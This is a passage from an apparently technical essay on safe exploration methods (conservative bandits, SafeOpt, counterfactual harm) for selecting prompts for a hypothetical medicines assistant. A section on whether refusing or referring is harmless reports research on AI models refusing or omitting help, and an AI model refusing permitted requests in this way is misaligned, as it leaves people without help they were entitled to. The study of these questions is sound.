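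Giving harm a sensible weight also doesn't make the learning safe. With *H* = 100, B is the best candidate by a clear margin, but the reward from one conversation can be anything from −100 to 1. UCB's usual guarantee requires the bonus for uncertainty to grow in proportion to that range, so the bonus is 101 times larger and the selector takes far longer to settle on a candidate. Over 100,000 conversations, an approximate solution of the formula has it using B about 38,000 times, A about 33,000 times and C about 29,000 times. Around 130 people come to serious harm, compared with roughly 380 when the selector ignored harm and a limit of 50. Methods that take account of how rarely the large losses occur need fewer trials, but they too can detect that C is dangerous only after it has injured people.

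Subtracting a weighted harm rate from the ordinary reward is a sound approach when harms are bounded. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and derives a bound on excess harm from the bound on total regret. If the best action is usually clearly better than the next best, the harm bound shrinks almost as fast as the regret bound. The harm bound applies to the method's final policy.

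### Harm compared with what?

Outcome counts can also fail to show whether a choice caused harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so a selector that scores only survival rates them equally. But treatment 1 kills nobody, whereas half of the people treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

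Richens and colleagues therefore define harm as the amount by which a person would have been better off under some default action, or zero if the default would have been worse. They subtract this harm, multiplied by a "harm aversion" *λ*, from ordinary utility. A selector with *λ* = 0 is indifferent between the two treatments, and one with any positive *λ* prefers the first. Nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient under the default, so calculating harm requires a causal model as well as outcome data. In the medicines example, the people who come to harm under A are those who wait for the pharmacy to open. If they would also have waited without an assistant, then A harms nobody relative to that default.

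Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that comparisons of this sort can form a cycle. In their invented example, one in six patients with latent tuberculosis dies within a year if untreated, and the others stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave half with an extensively drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. Compared patient by patient, strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half the patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. An operator that replaced its current prompt whenever a new one helped at least as many people as it harmed could make two apparent improvements and end up with a prompt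 worse than its first.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which cannot produce a circular ranking. If the six outcomes are scored from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. But the circular ranking depends on changing the default at every step and on counting how many people are worse off while ignoring by how much. If one default is fixed in advance, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives each option a single number, so it ranks the options consistently.

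### What a vanishing average allows

The standard bandit guarantee is that average regret, *R*ₜ/*T*, approaches zero. If each of *N* disasters adds as much regret as losing *D* helpful answers, together they add *ND*/*T* to the average, which approaches zero for any finite *N* and *D*. Ten deaths, each counted as a million lost helpful answers, add 10 to the average after a million conversations, but only 0.01 after a billion. Even if disasters continue forever, in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, only about √*T* of them happen by round *T*, so they add about *D*/√*T* to the average, which still approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for a much stronger guarantee, that the total probability of a catastrophe over the whole run should approach zero.

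*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves a similar gap for a controller that must keep a system near a target without knowing one of the system's parameters. Each step outside a tolerated range counts as one mistake, however large the deviation. The number of mistakes can grow arbitrarily slowly while the worst deviation is unbounded. Conversely, the control law with the smallest possible worst deviation has regret that grows in proportion to time when every deviation is penalised. At least in that problem, neither low regret nor worst-case safety guarantees the other.

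An average is enough in some situations. Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, because there is time to collect data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. The aim is then to come within the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

of the total utility that a well-behaved system would achieve. Here *ρ* is the most that a single decision can matter, and *k* is the number of decisions that the system makes before it can learn from a given one. Christiano notes that the bound means something only when *ρk* is small compared with everything at stake.

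Delay alone can break that condition. If the medicines assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day and hospital records take four weeks to reach the operator, *k* is 28,000. A selector that used C throughout would cause about 112 serious harms before it received data on the first.

### How many conversations a safety test needs

An operator might decide to test each candidate for harm before letting the selector use it freely. How many harm-free conversations would it take to show, with 95% confidence, that a candidate causes fewer than 5 serious harms per 10,000? A candidate exactly at the limit gets through *n* conversations without harm with probability (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ, so the operator needs

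$$(1-0.0005)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9995} \approx 5{,}990$$

or about 6,000 conversations. C would cause about 24 serious harms in that many. It would almost certainly fail the test, but the people it injured would have paid for the knowledge. Stopping at the first harm would reduce 24 to 1.

B, by contrast, is well within the limit, but it has only about a 30% chance (0.9998^6,000) of getting through 6,000 conversations without causing harm. The test would therefore reject the best permitted candidate about seven times in ten. Even A would pass only about 55% of the time. A fairer test would use 34,000 conversations and allow up to 10 serious harms. It would give the operator the same 95% protection against a candidate at the limit, and B would pass more than nine times in ten. But testing B this way would be expected to cause about seven serious harms, and C would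 injure 11 people before the operator could reject it.

These figures assume that the operator learns of every harm. If it learns of only half, 6,000 conversations with no reported harm support a limit of 10 per 10,000 instead of 5. The figures also apply to users as a whole. To show that a candidate is safe enough for pregnant women, for example, the operator would need 6,000 harm-free conversations with pregnant women, unless it had reason to think that evidence from other users applied to them.

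### The argument that safe trial and error is impossible

The trouble with testing seems to go deeper than sample size. One can argue that no selector can learn by trial and error without risking irreparable harm, on four premises:

1. The selector can learn how harmful a candidate is only by using it.
2. It does not know any candidate to be acceptable.
3. Evidence from one case says nothing about another.
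4. Nothing can undo the harm.

The selector's first choice may be dangerous, by the second premise. By the first premise it could not have found this out beforehand, and by the fourth it cannot repair the harm afterwards. Even if the first conversation goes well, by the third premise that success provides no evidence, so the selector faces the same risk with the next user. At C's rate of 40 serious harms per 10,000 conversations, the chance of getting through 1,000 conversations without one is under 2%.

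In the standard illustration, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward for ever and which to low reward for ever. Hutter gave an early version in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), where the first choice fixes every later reward at 1 or at 0. Whatever a policy chooses, there is a world in which that choice is wrong.

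Choosing at random doesn't help. If the agent picks the first action with probability *q*, its expected total reward is *qT* in one world and (1 − *q*)*T* in the other. The smaller of these is at most *T*/2, whereas an agent that knew which world it was in would get *T*. Regret therefore grows in proportion to *T* in at least one world. The example doesn't use the third premise, because a single choice determines the total reward.

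One response is to change the definition of success. Hutter suggests counting the wrong turn as one mistake instead of *T* lost rewards, and calls this "fairer", since the agent had too little information to choose well. But fairness to the agent doesn't matter if a user has died. Plaut and colleagues criticise definitions that compare an agent only with the best possible performance from its current state, because an agent that enters Hell can then count as successful. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) observes that an agent can even meet one such standard by steering into a trap, where acting optimally is easy.

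Requiring an agent to always find the best course eventually increases the risk of harm. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that must eventually act optimally in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying every action, because in some of those environments the action starts to yield more reward later. Assuming that the agent can't get near-perfect reward forever, they proved that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to cause. They had the agent's own destruction in mind, but the theorem also applies to the death of a user.

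A selector with three prompts has a much narrower task and could drop one of them permanently. UCB never drops a candidate, because its bonus for one that it hasn't been trying grows with the logarithm of time. It therefore keeps returning to every candidate, including the most dangerous, at longer and longer intervals.

### Two theorems on caution

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove two impossibility results in a model where the agent can always decline to act. In each round, the agent sees an input *x*, a list of numbers describing the situation, and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well at the origin, which represents the most familiar kind of input, and the distance from the origin, ‖*x*‖, measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing changes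 by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs, so similar inputs have similar rewards. For the medicines assistant, committing could mean answering under C, and abstaining giving no answer.

The first theorem assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a distribution in which the average distance from the origin is infinite, which can happen when very unfamiliar inputs are not rare enough. Under this assumption, there is a reward function for which every algorithm that always commits in the first round, before it knows anything, has infinite expected regret.

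For the proof, suppose committing earns 1 − *L*‖*x*‖. An agent that commits in the first round could have earned 0 by abstaining, so its regret in that round is at least *L*‖*x*₁‖ − 1, which is infinite on average. With small changes, the proof also applies to an agent that begins by abstaining for a fixed number of rounds, or that commits with some constant probability. It therefore applies to standard bandit methods that start by trying every option once.

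In the second theorem, every input lies at distance *T* from the origin, where *T* is also the number of rounds. No algorithm can then guarantee regret that grows more slowly than *T*. The proof compares a good world, where committing always earns 1, with a bad world, where it earns 1 − *L*‖*x*‖, which is 1 − *LT* for these inputs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent ever commits. Until it does, it sees only the reward for abstaining, which is the same in both worlds, so *p* is the same in both. When *T* is greater than 1/*L*, committing even once in the bad world costs *LT* − 1, and never committing in the good world costs *T*. Hence

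$$\text{regret in the bad world} \ge p\,(LT-1), \qquad \text{regret in the good world} \ge (1-p)\,T$$

If *p* is at least one half, the first quantity is at least (*LT* − 1)/2. Otherwise the second is more than *T*/2. Either way, regret grows in proportion to *T* in one of the worlds.

The first theorem's extreme conclusion depends on an infinite average, which no real stream of questions has. But a first trial made without looking at the input can still do any amount of harm, depending on how strange that input is. An agent that looks at the input before deciding avoids this problem, as Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does by committing only within a trusted region.

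The second theorem is more troubling because it holds even though the agent always has a safe option and knows that similar inputs have similar rewards. The agent can avoid all harm by abstaining forever, but then, if it is in the good world, it never finds out. To learn safely, it also needs something else, such as a supply of familiar cases to start from.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed *T*, since a long enough run would make up for any finite loss. So even this model treats catastrophe as a loss that reward can offset, though the loss has no upper limit. The theorems also concern whether to use one existing policy, and nobody has proved them for a choice among written specifications.

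### Which premise to deny

A method can learn safely only if at least one of the four premises is false. Plaut and colleagues group earlier theoretical work similarly, by whether it assumes that all errors are recoverable, gives the agent prior knowledge, or lets the agent ask for outside help.

Some harm can be found before a specification is used, so the premise that only use reveals harm is false as a general claim. A pharmacist who read C's text could see that it gives out personal doses, and an operator can generate answers to old questions without sending them to anyone. Plaut and colleagues concede that learning purely by trying actions is hopeless when some actions are catastrophic, but they reply that in the real world one can also ask for help. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that when people can foresee the dangerous behaviour, developers often just forbid it in code. For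 example, a filter could block any answer that names a dose above the maximum in the leaflet.

The premise still holds for harms that nobody foresaw or that tests do not reproduce. For example, GovAI says that extremely long chats can weaken a model's safeguards, and evaluations may not cover them. It also notes that some violations are hard to notice, since a user may not realise that a model has manipulated them. Even using the candidate may not reveal the harm then, so the selector is in a worse position than the premise implies.

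Operators usually start with at least one acceptable candidate, since most already have a prompt in service, and its record may cover far more than 6,000 conversations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests learning a baseline from expert demonstrations and then limiting how far exploration may depart from it. But a fallback is seldom harmless. Candidate A injures people by making them wait, so the value of 0 that Liaw and Plaut assign to abstaining would be too generous here. They also observe that methods with a fallback generally assume that the harm in any one round is bounded and that the fallback stays within the limit by a known margin. If the limit were 5 serious harms per 10,000 conversations, A's margin would be 4, but an operator would need a long record to know that.

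Hardly anyone believes the third premise as it stands, because all learning carries evidence from one case to another. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) shows how much this can achieve when the same unknown quantity recurs in every episode. The controller acts on a deliberately low estimate of it, which gives up some reward but is safe as long as the estimate does not exceed the true value. Each episode narrows the margin of error, so the estimate can rise towards that value. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, for a *δ* that the designer chooses, the controller stays safe in every episode, and a bound on its regret tightens as information accumulates. The second premise also fails here, because acting on the lowest possible value is safe from the start.

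The weak point is the judgement that two cases are alike. The sentence-comparison program rated questions about cakes and bombs as similar, so a selector relying on it would have confidently applied evidence about one to the other. A selector that has seen only adults can't tell from those cases whether a dose that suits adults also suits children. It can find out from a pharmacist or a textbook, or by trying the dose on a child, which risks harming the child.

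Learning theory most often avoids the problem of irreparable harm by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. Many results do this by assuming that the learner can get from any situation to any other. Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms built on this assumption may fail catastrophically in real environments because they disregard the possibility of catastrophic failure. The assumption may be close enough to the truth for low-stakes decisions, although Christiano warns that things can also go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

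In bandit theory, the assumption that mistakes are recoverable is especially easy to miss. After a patient goes to hospital, the next conversation is with someone else, and the service carries on as before. The selector has recovered, but the injured patient gains nothing from the better answers that later users receive.

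## Keeping to a specification already known to be acceptable

The selector can get round the argument that safe trial and error is impossible by starting from a specification whose record is already good enough. It uses that specification as the baseline and returns to it whenever a trial looks too risky.

The best-developed version of this idea began with *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a fictional firm, Zonlex, whose manager wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. *Conservative Bandits* and the papers that followed it prove their results for abstract options with numerical rewards, not for written specifications.

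### The budget

Let μ₀ be the baseline's average reward. Wu and colleagues require that after every round *t*

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t$$

The left side is the expected total reward of the options the selector has picked so far. The right side is a fraction 1 − α of the reward the baseline would have produced in the same time, so α is the share the operator is willing to lose (0.1 for Zonlex). The condition has to hold at every moment because later gains can't help a firm that has already run out of cash.

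The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each round with the baseline adds αμ₀ to the budget, and a round with option *i* adds μᵢ − (1 − α)μ₀, which is negative if the option is much worse than the baseline.

Suppose the baseline helps in half of all conversations, so μ₀ = 0.5, and α is 0.1. The selector must then average at least 0.45 per conversation. A baseline conversation exceeds this minimum by 0.05 on average, and a trial that scores zero falls short of it by 0.45. Nine baseline conversations therefore offset one such trial, because their expected total of 4.5 is exactly the minimum for ten conversations. The ratio is (1 − α)/α for any value of μ₀, so an operator willing to lose only 1% would need 99 baseline conversations per trial.

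### The algorithm and its price

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts each round with the ordinary upper confidence bound rule, which proposes a candidate *j*. The selector then works out the lowest value that the budget could plausibly have if it accepted the proposal:

$$\xi_t = n_0\mu_0 + \sum_{i\ge 1} n_i\lambda_i + \lambda_j - (1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of times the selector has used option *i*, and λᵢ is the lowest average for that option that the evidence allows. If ξ is zero or more, the selector uses the proposed candidate. Otherwise it uses the baseline. It thus uses optimistic estimates to choose what to try and pessimistic estimates to decide whether trying it is acceptable. An untested option gets no credit at first, but the selector recalculates λ for past rounds too, so early trials of a good option count for more later.

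With probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ that the operator chooses, the constraint holds in every round and regret after *T* rounds is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where *K* is the number of alternatives and *L* grows only logarithmically with *T*. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the price of caution, the reward lost by using a mediocre baseline while the budget builds up. Halving α doubles it.

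A simpler scheme would use the baseline until the budget covered everything that UCB could possibly lose, then switch to UCB for good. Its worst-case regret is larger than UCB's by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example, however long it runs. Conservative UCB instead adds a term to UCB's regret, and this term matters less as UCB's regret grows. Wu and colleagues proved that some extra regret is unavoidable. Over a long enough run, any algorithm that keeps the constraint has regret of at least the order of *K*/(αμ₀) in some problem, even if the constraint has to hold only at the end. The extra regret is smaller when the baseline is nearly the best option and the alternatives are clearly worse, because the selector discards them quickly and loses little while it waits.

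### Variants

The baseline may suit some questions better than others. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) assumes that rewards are linear in a list of features describing the question and the option. Its selector accepts a proposal only if the constraint would hold under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. It falls back on the baseline a limited number of times, however long it runs. In simulations with 100 options, an unconstrained selector broke the constraint in many of the first 1,000 rounds, and the conservative one never did. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) covers selectors that know only how likely each kind of question is, with a further fixed loss. Both papers apply the constraint to a single total, so better answers for adults could offset worse ones for children.

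Much of the regret added by the constraint comes from loose estimates. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a selector that could check the constraint exactly, and it had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB. They changed the real algorithm so that it adds up the rewards it has received, minus a margin for luck, and looks for another candidate that passes the check when the first proposal fails, before resorting to the baseline. In the least favourable of 70 simulated problems, these changes cut regret by more than half. They also tested a version that has to satisfy the constraint only at regular checkpoints, which leaves more room to explore in between. That may suit a manager who reviews revenue every few days, but it allows losses to build up between reviews.

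Bad luck can make actual reward violate the constraint even when expected reward satisfies it. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the constraint to the reward the selector has actually received. Before each trial, their selector checks that the total would still be sufficient if the trial earned zero, which is the nine-for-one calculation above. A helpful answer then adds 0.55 to the budget and an unhelpful one removes 0.45. The constraint holds with certainty, and the extra regret does not grow with time. But the proof requires the baseline's reward to be constant, or at least to stay within a known range above zero. Single answers under A are sometimes worth nothing, so the guarantee as it stands doesn't apply to the medicines assistant.

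Sometimes the only feedback is which of two answers a user prefers. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, show that the check used by Kazerouni and colleagues can then make regret grow in proportion to time, because preferences reveal only differences in quality, not its level. Falling back on the baseline is also a problem, since comparing it with itself provides no information. Deb and colleagues instead pair the baseline with whichever promising option would be most informative, and their constraint counts only the better of the two. For the medicines assistant, that could mean showing a user A's referral next to C's tailored dose. The constraint would hold even if the dose were harmful, and the user might take it.

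An operator may also have withdrawn the old specification, so the selector can't earn budget by going back to it. In *SHPRR* (2026), the selector has a fixed allowance for falling short of such a baseline and must stay within it throughout.

### When a choice changes what comes next

These methods assume that a choice affects only the current round. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the state the agent chooses from next, so an action that seems to fit the budget now may lead to a state where even the baseline does badly. Someone who has taken too many tablets on C's advice may come back the next day, when A's referral will help them less than it would have the day before. Returning to the baseline may then not rebuild the budget.

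Before adopting a new policy, the researchers' algorithm therefore makes a pessimistic estimate of what the policy would earn over a whole stretch of time. In a simulated stock-control problem, the algorithm met the constraint throughout, while the unconstrained version often broke it early on. Regret still grows at the usual rate of √*T*, but the number of steps that use the baseline can also grow that fast, whereas it stays nearly constant in the bandit problem.

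The proof again assumes that under any policy the agent eventually gets from every state to every other, so every mistake is recoverable. This fits a warehouse, which can always restock, but the guarantee doesn't cover irreversible harms such as death or permanent liver damage.

### The medicines assistant on a helpfulness budget

Suppose the health service makes A its baseline, counts helpful answers as reward and sets α to 0.1. A helps in half of all conversations, so the selector must use A for nine conversations before its first trial, as in the example. C is the most dangerous candidate, but it helps in 75% of conversations. On average, a conversation under C adds 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 to the budget, six times as much as one under A, so the more the selector uses C, the more trials it can run.

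In an approximate calculation for Conservative UCB over 100,000 conversations, with δ = 0.05 and the simplest margins of error that Wu and colleagues give, the selector uses A about 1,300 times, B about 10,000 times and C about 89,000 times. About 360 people come to serious harm, even though the constraint holds throughout. Ordinary UCB harmed about 380, and the operator's limit was 50. The selector uses A for the last time when it has tried C fewer than 200 times, and at that point there is about an even chance that C has not yet injured anyone.

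### Counting the budget in harms

The operator could instead give each conversation without a serious harm a reward of 1. A's average reward is then 0.9999, and α has to be tiny, because an α of 0.1 would permit a serious harm in one conversation out of ten. To reproduce the limit of 5 per 10,000, α must be about 0.0004. Each conversation under A then adds 0.0004 to the budget and a trial that causes a serious harm removes 0.9995, so the selector needs about 2,500 conversations under A before its first trial.

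If a trial is immediately known to have been harmless, the selector can start the next one right away. Under Du and colleagues' rule, a selector that kept proposing C would use it for about 250 conversations on average before someone was injured, and would then need about 2,200 conversations under A before it could try C again. Total harm would stay close to the limit of 5 per 10,000 and C would get only a tenth of the traffic, a far better result than under the helpfulness budget.

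But hospital records take four weeks to arrive. A strict selector would have to count every trial without a result yet as a harm, which would limit it to one trial per 2,500 conversations. At 1,000 conversations a day, that is about 11 trials before the first result arrives. This is safe, but it would take many years to find out how dangerous C is.

A budget also lets the selector save up unused allowance. After a year on A, or 365,000 conversations, it would have saved enough to use C for the next 41,700 conversations. C would injure about 167 people in those six weeks without breaking the constraint. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by applying the limit to each episode separately.

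All these figures depend on knowing the most harm that one trial can do. If a hospital admission counted as 100 lost answers in a combined score, offsetting a single trial would take about 2,050 conversations under A. If the harm is irreparable, no number of conversations can offset it.

### Knowing what the baseline is worth

Most of these papers begin by assuming that the operator knows the baseline's average reward, since the baseline has been in use for a long time. Wu and colleagues also give a version that estimates this reward as it runs, with regret of the same order.

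For rare harms, though, estimating the rate takes a very long record. Suppose A has caused one serious harm in 10,000 conversations. With 95% confidence, its true rate could still be as high as 4.7 per 10,000. If the operator assumes that rate, A's margin below the limit almost disappears, and one trial requires nearly 40,000 conversations under A. With ten harms in 100,000 conversations, the upper bound falls to 1.7 per 10,000, and one trial requires about 3,000. An upgrade to the language model could also make the record out of date.

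Uncertainty about the baseline can also make a selector more cautious than it needs to be. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) considers a candidate identical to the baseline. Suppose the data put the average for both somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A check that uses the lowest value for the candidate and the highest for the baseline gives 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, so the selector rejects the candidate. But the two averages are equal, so the candidate would add at least 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the budget. Cheng's selector avoids this error by bounding the difference directly instead of bounding each average separately.

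In simulations where the selector had past data on varied options, the direct comparison reduced its use of the baseline from 88.2% of rounds to 19.4%. Reassessing earlier choices as new data came in reduced it further, to 0.5%. When the past data came from the baseline alone, the selector still used the baseline in 91.8% of rounds with the direct comparison, and in 12.1% with reassessment. An operator could learn a good deal about A from a long log of referrals under A, but little about C. Baseline data are more useful if the baseline uses each option at least some of the time, which *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) assumes it does.

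### Is refusing or referring harmless?

An operator without a well-tested specification may do harm by choosing as its baseline one that refuses doubtful questions or refers them to a professional, even though this avoids giving bad advice. Research on medical AI suggests that omissions do a lot of harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents a benchmark built from medical consultations, which counts omissions as well as bad recommendations and includes a "do nothing" option to measure the harm of inaction. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), up to 24.6% of cases in that benchmark received recommendations that could cause severe harm, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. These are physicians' judgements of what could happen, and an omission may be one missing item in an otherwise full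 answer, so the figures don't measure how often refusals cause harm.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful content and harmful omissions separately. The six models it tested had average omission scores from 0.79 to 2.28, while four of them scored below 0.5 for harmful content. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for content and 1.13 for omissions. An Opus model did the scoring, and Opus also had the lowest omission score of the six, so the ranking deserves some caution. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of harm is a reason to be careful when training a selector on automatic safety scores, because a guard model that looks only for dangerous content would give a refusal a nearly perfect score.

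Refusals can also hurt people who are in distress. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a sudden switch to a scripted referral can feel like rejection and leave a user isolated, though it reports users' descriptions rather than a measured rate of harm. The child safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) consistently called refusal harmful because it misses a chance to support the child. Better wording may help. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tries to produce more supportive refusals, but warns that badly judged ones may still give false reassurance or worsen distress.

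A specification that requires a referral also has to cover what happens if the user declines. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines 150 conversations about suicidal thoughts for each chatbot, and its list of possibly harmful responses includes dropping the referral after the user declines it.

Refusal can still be a good baseline in some cases. In the medicines example, A has the lowest harm rate of the three, but its harms are harder for an operator to count than C's. When C injures someone, the log contains the dose, whereas someone harmed by A has closed the chat and waited for the pharmacy to open, and the hospital is unlikely to record that an assistant was involved. If A caused 6 serious harms per 10,000 conversations and the operator had noticed only one, A would break the limit by itself, and each return to it would expose a user to more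 danger than a trial of B.

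## Admitting untested specifications one cautious step at a time

A budget lets good conversations offset bad ones. A stricter approach sets a limit on every choice and assumes that a specification very similar to an acceptable one is probably acceptable too. This contradicts the premise that evidence from one case is irrelevant to another. The selector estimates harm and usefulness separately and chooses only from a set of candidates classed as safe. Each result may add similar candidates to that set. Researchers developed these methods for drug doses, machine settings and abstract options, not for written specifications.

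### A limit on every choice

The simplest versions assume that each option is a list of numbers, such as the amounts of several drugs in a mixture, and that average reward is a linear function of those numbers. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, start from a baseline with a known reward and require every later choice to have an average reward above a slightly lower threshold, which leaves room for exploration. At first the selector tries small random changes to the baseline. As results come in, it works outwards from the option with the highest guaranteed reward.

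In their simulation, the threshold was 80% of the baseline's reward, which allowed an exploratory choice to be about 22% random. The selector stayed above the threshold in all 250 runs. Kazerouni and colleagues' method, which limits only the running total, fell below it early on, though it lost less reward at first.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, add a version in which safety has its own unknown weights and its own feedback. A candidate with features *x* is eligible in round *t* only if

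$$x^\top\hat\mu_t - \beta_t\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,q_b$$

*μ̂* holds the estimated weights for safety, *V* records which combinations of features the selector has already tried, and *q*_b is the baseline's safety score. The square root is large for candidates unlike any tried so far, and the selector subtracts *β* times this margin from the estimated safety score. CCLUB adds a similar margin to its safety estimate, so it favours unfamiliar prompts, whereas this rule excludes them. Under this rule, regret still grows only at about the rate of √*T*, and the number of times the selector falls back on the baseline grows with the logarithm of *T*.

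Both methods explore by blending the baseline with something new, but a prompt can't be nine parts "refer everyone to a pharmacist" and one part "work out a dose". An operator could instead assign prompts at random, giving most users one prompt and a few users another, as some bandit methods do. For the medicines assistant, the most helpful random split within the limit of 5 serious harms per 10,000 conversations would use B about 92% of the time and C about 8%. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, object that such a policy is safe only in aggregate. Everyone assigned C would face eight times the permitted risk, and some users would continue to be assigned C indefinitely.

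### SafeOpt

A selector can do without blending if it has a measure of distance between candidates. The best-known method of this type is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries. It starts from a "seed set" of options known to be safe. It models the unknown safety function as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every option an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, with σ smallest near options already tried. It also assumes that safety changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. An untested option *x′* joins the safe set if some option *x* already in the set satisfies

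$$\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; h$$

where *d* is the distance between the two options and *h* is the safety threshold. The first two terms are the lowest value that *x* could plausibly have, and the third is the most that safety could fall on the way from *x* to *x′*.

The same test works for harm rates with the signs reversed. Suppose A has produced ten harms in 100,000 conversations, which gives an upper bound of 1.7 per 10,000 on its harm rate. That is 3.3 below the limit of 5. If harm rises by at most 1 per 10,000 for each unit of distance, the selector can admit every prompt within 3.3 units of A. Once one of those prompts has a long enough record, the selector can repeat the test from that prompt to reach others further from A.

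In each round, SafeOpt considers options in the safe set that might be the best, and options near the edge whose results might allow new ones into the set. It tries the one whose value is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always took the most promising safe option. That rule sometimes got stuck because options near the edge are often mediocre, and it skipped the ones whose results would have allowed better options into the set.

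They proved that, with a probability the operator chooses, every option SafeOpt tries is safe, and that after enough rounds it finds nearly the best option it could safely reach. SafeOpt will never try a good candidate on the far side of a dangerous region, because no chain of safe steps leads to it. In tests on film ratings and on recordings from rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the threshold, whereas an ordinary optimistic method soon did.

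The original algorithm treats reward and safety as one quantity, so it can't represent a prompt that is both helpful and dangerous. StageOpt, described by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, models usefulness and each kind of harm separately. It first enlarges the safe set, then looks for the most useful option inside it. The researchers used it to choose spinal stimulation for patients, and report that it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better setting. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also uses separate models, to tune a communications network.

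### Where the guarantee comes from

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if *β* and *L* are right. The theory gives a formula for *β*, but the formula tends to produce margins so wide that the algorithm never explores. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of used a convenient number instead, such as 2, 3 or 4. To see whether this mattered, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function with a correct value for *L*. It tried something unsafe in 2,862 of the runs.

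Better formulas for *β* exist, but they require an upper bound on the unknown function's norm, a measure of how complicated it is. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice as long as safety depends on knowing this bound. In reply, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the bound from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

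Fiedler and colleagues propose a different algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety depends on *L* and on a limit on the error in each measurement. Engineers can often say how fast a temperature or a force could change, so *L* is easier to justify than an abstract norm. But a conversation either puts someone in hospital or doesn't, and one harmless conversation provides very little information about a rate of 5 in 10,000. If the operator allowed for the largest possible error in each result, LoSBO would never admit anything.

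The selector also cannot safely estimate *L* itself because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, the estimate requires trials that must already be safe. Someone has to supply *L* from outside, and if the value is too low, the selector can judge a harmful specification safe and try it.

### Pessimism and optimism about safety

All these methods are pessimistic about safety, since they use only what they have shown to be safe. Chen and colleagues' selector is optimistic. It keeps a lower bound on each candidate's harm rate and excludes a candidate only when that bound is above the limit. It then picks the remaining candidate with the highest plausible usefulness. It needs no baseline, similarity measure or value for *L*, but it begins by trying every candidate once.

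Writing μ for average usefulness, ν for the harm rate and τ for the limit, they measure regret as

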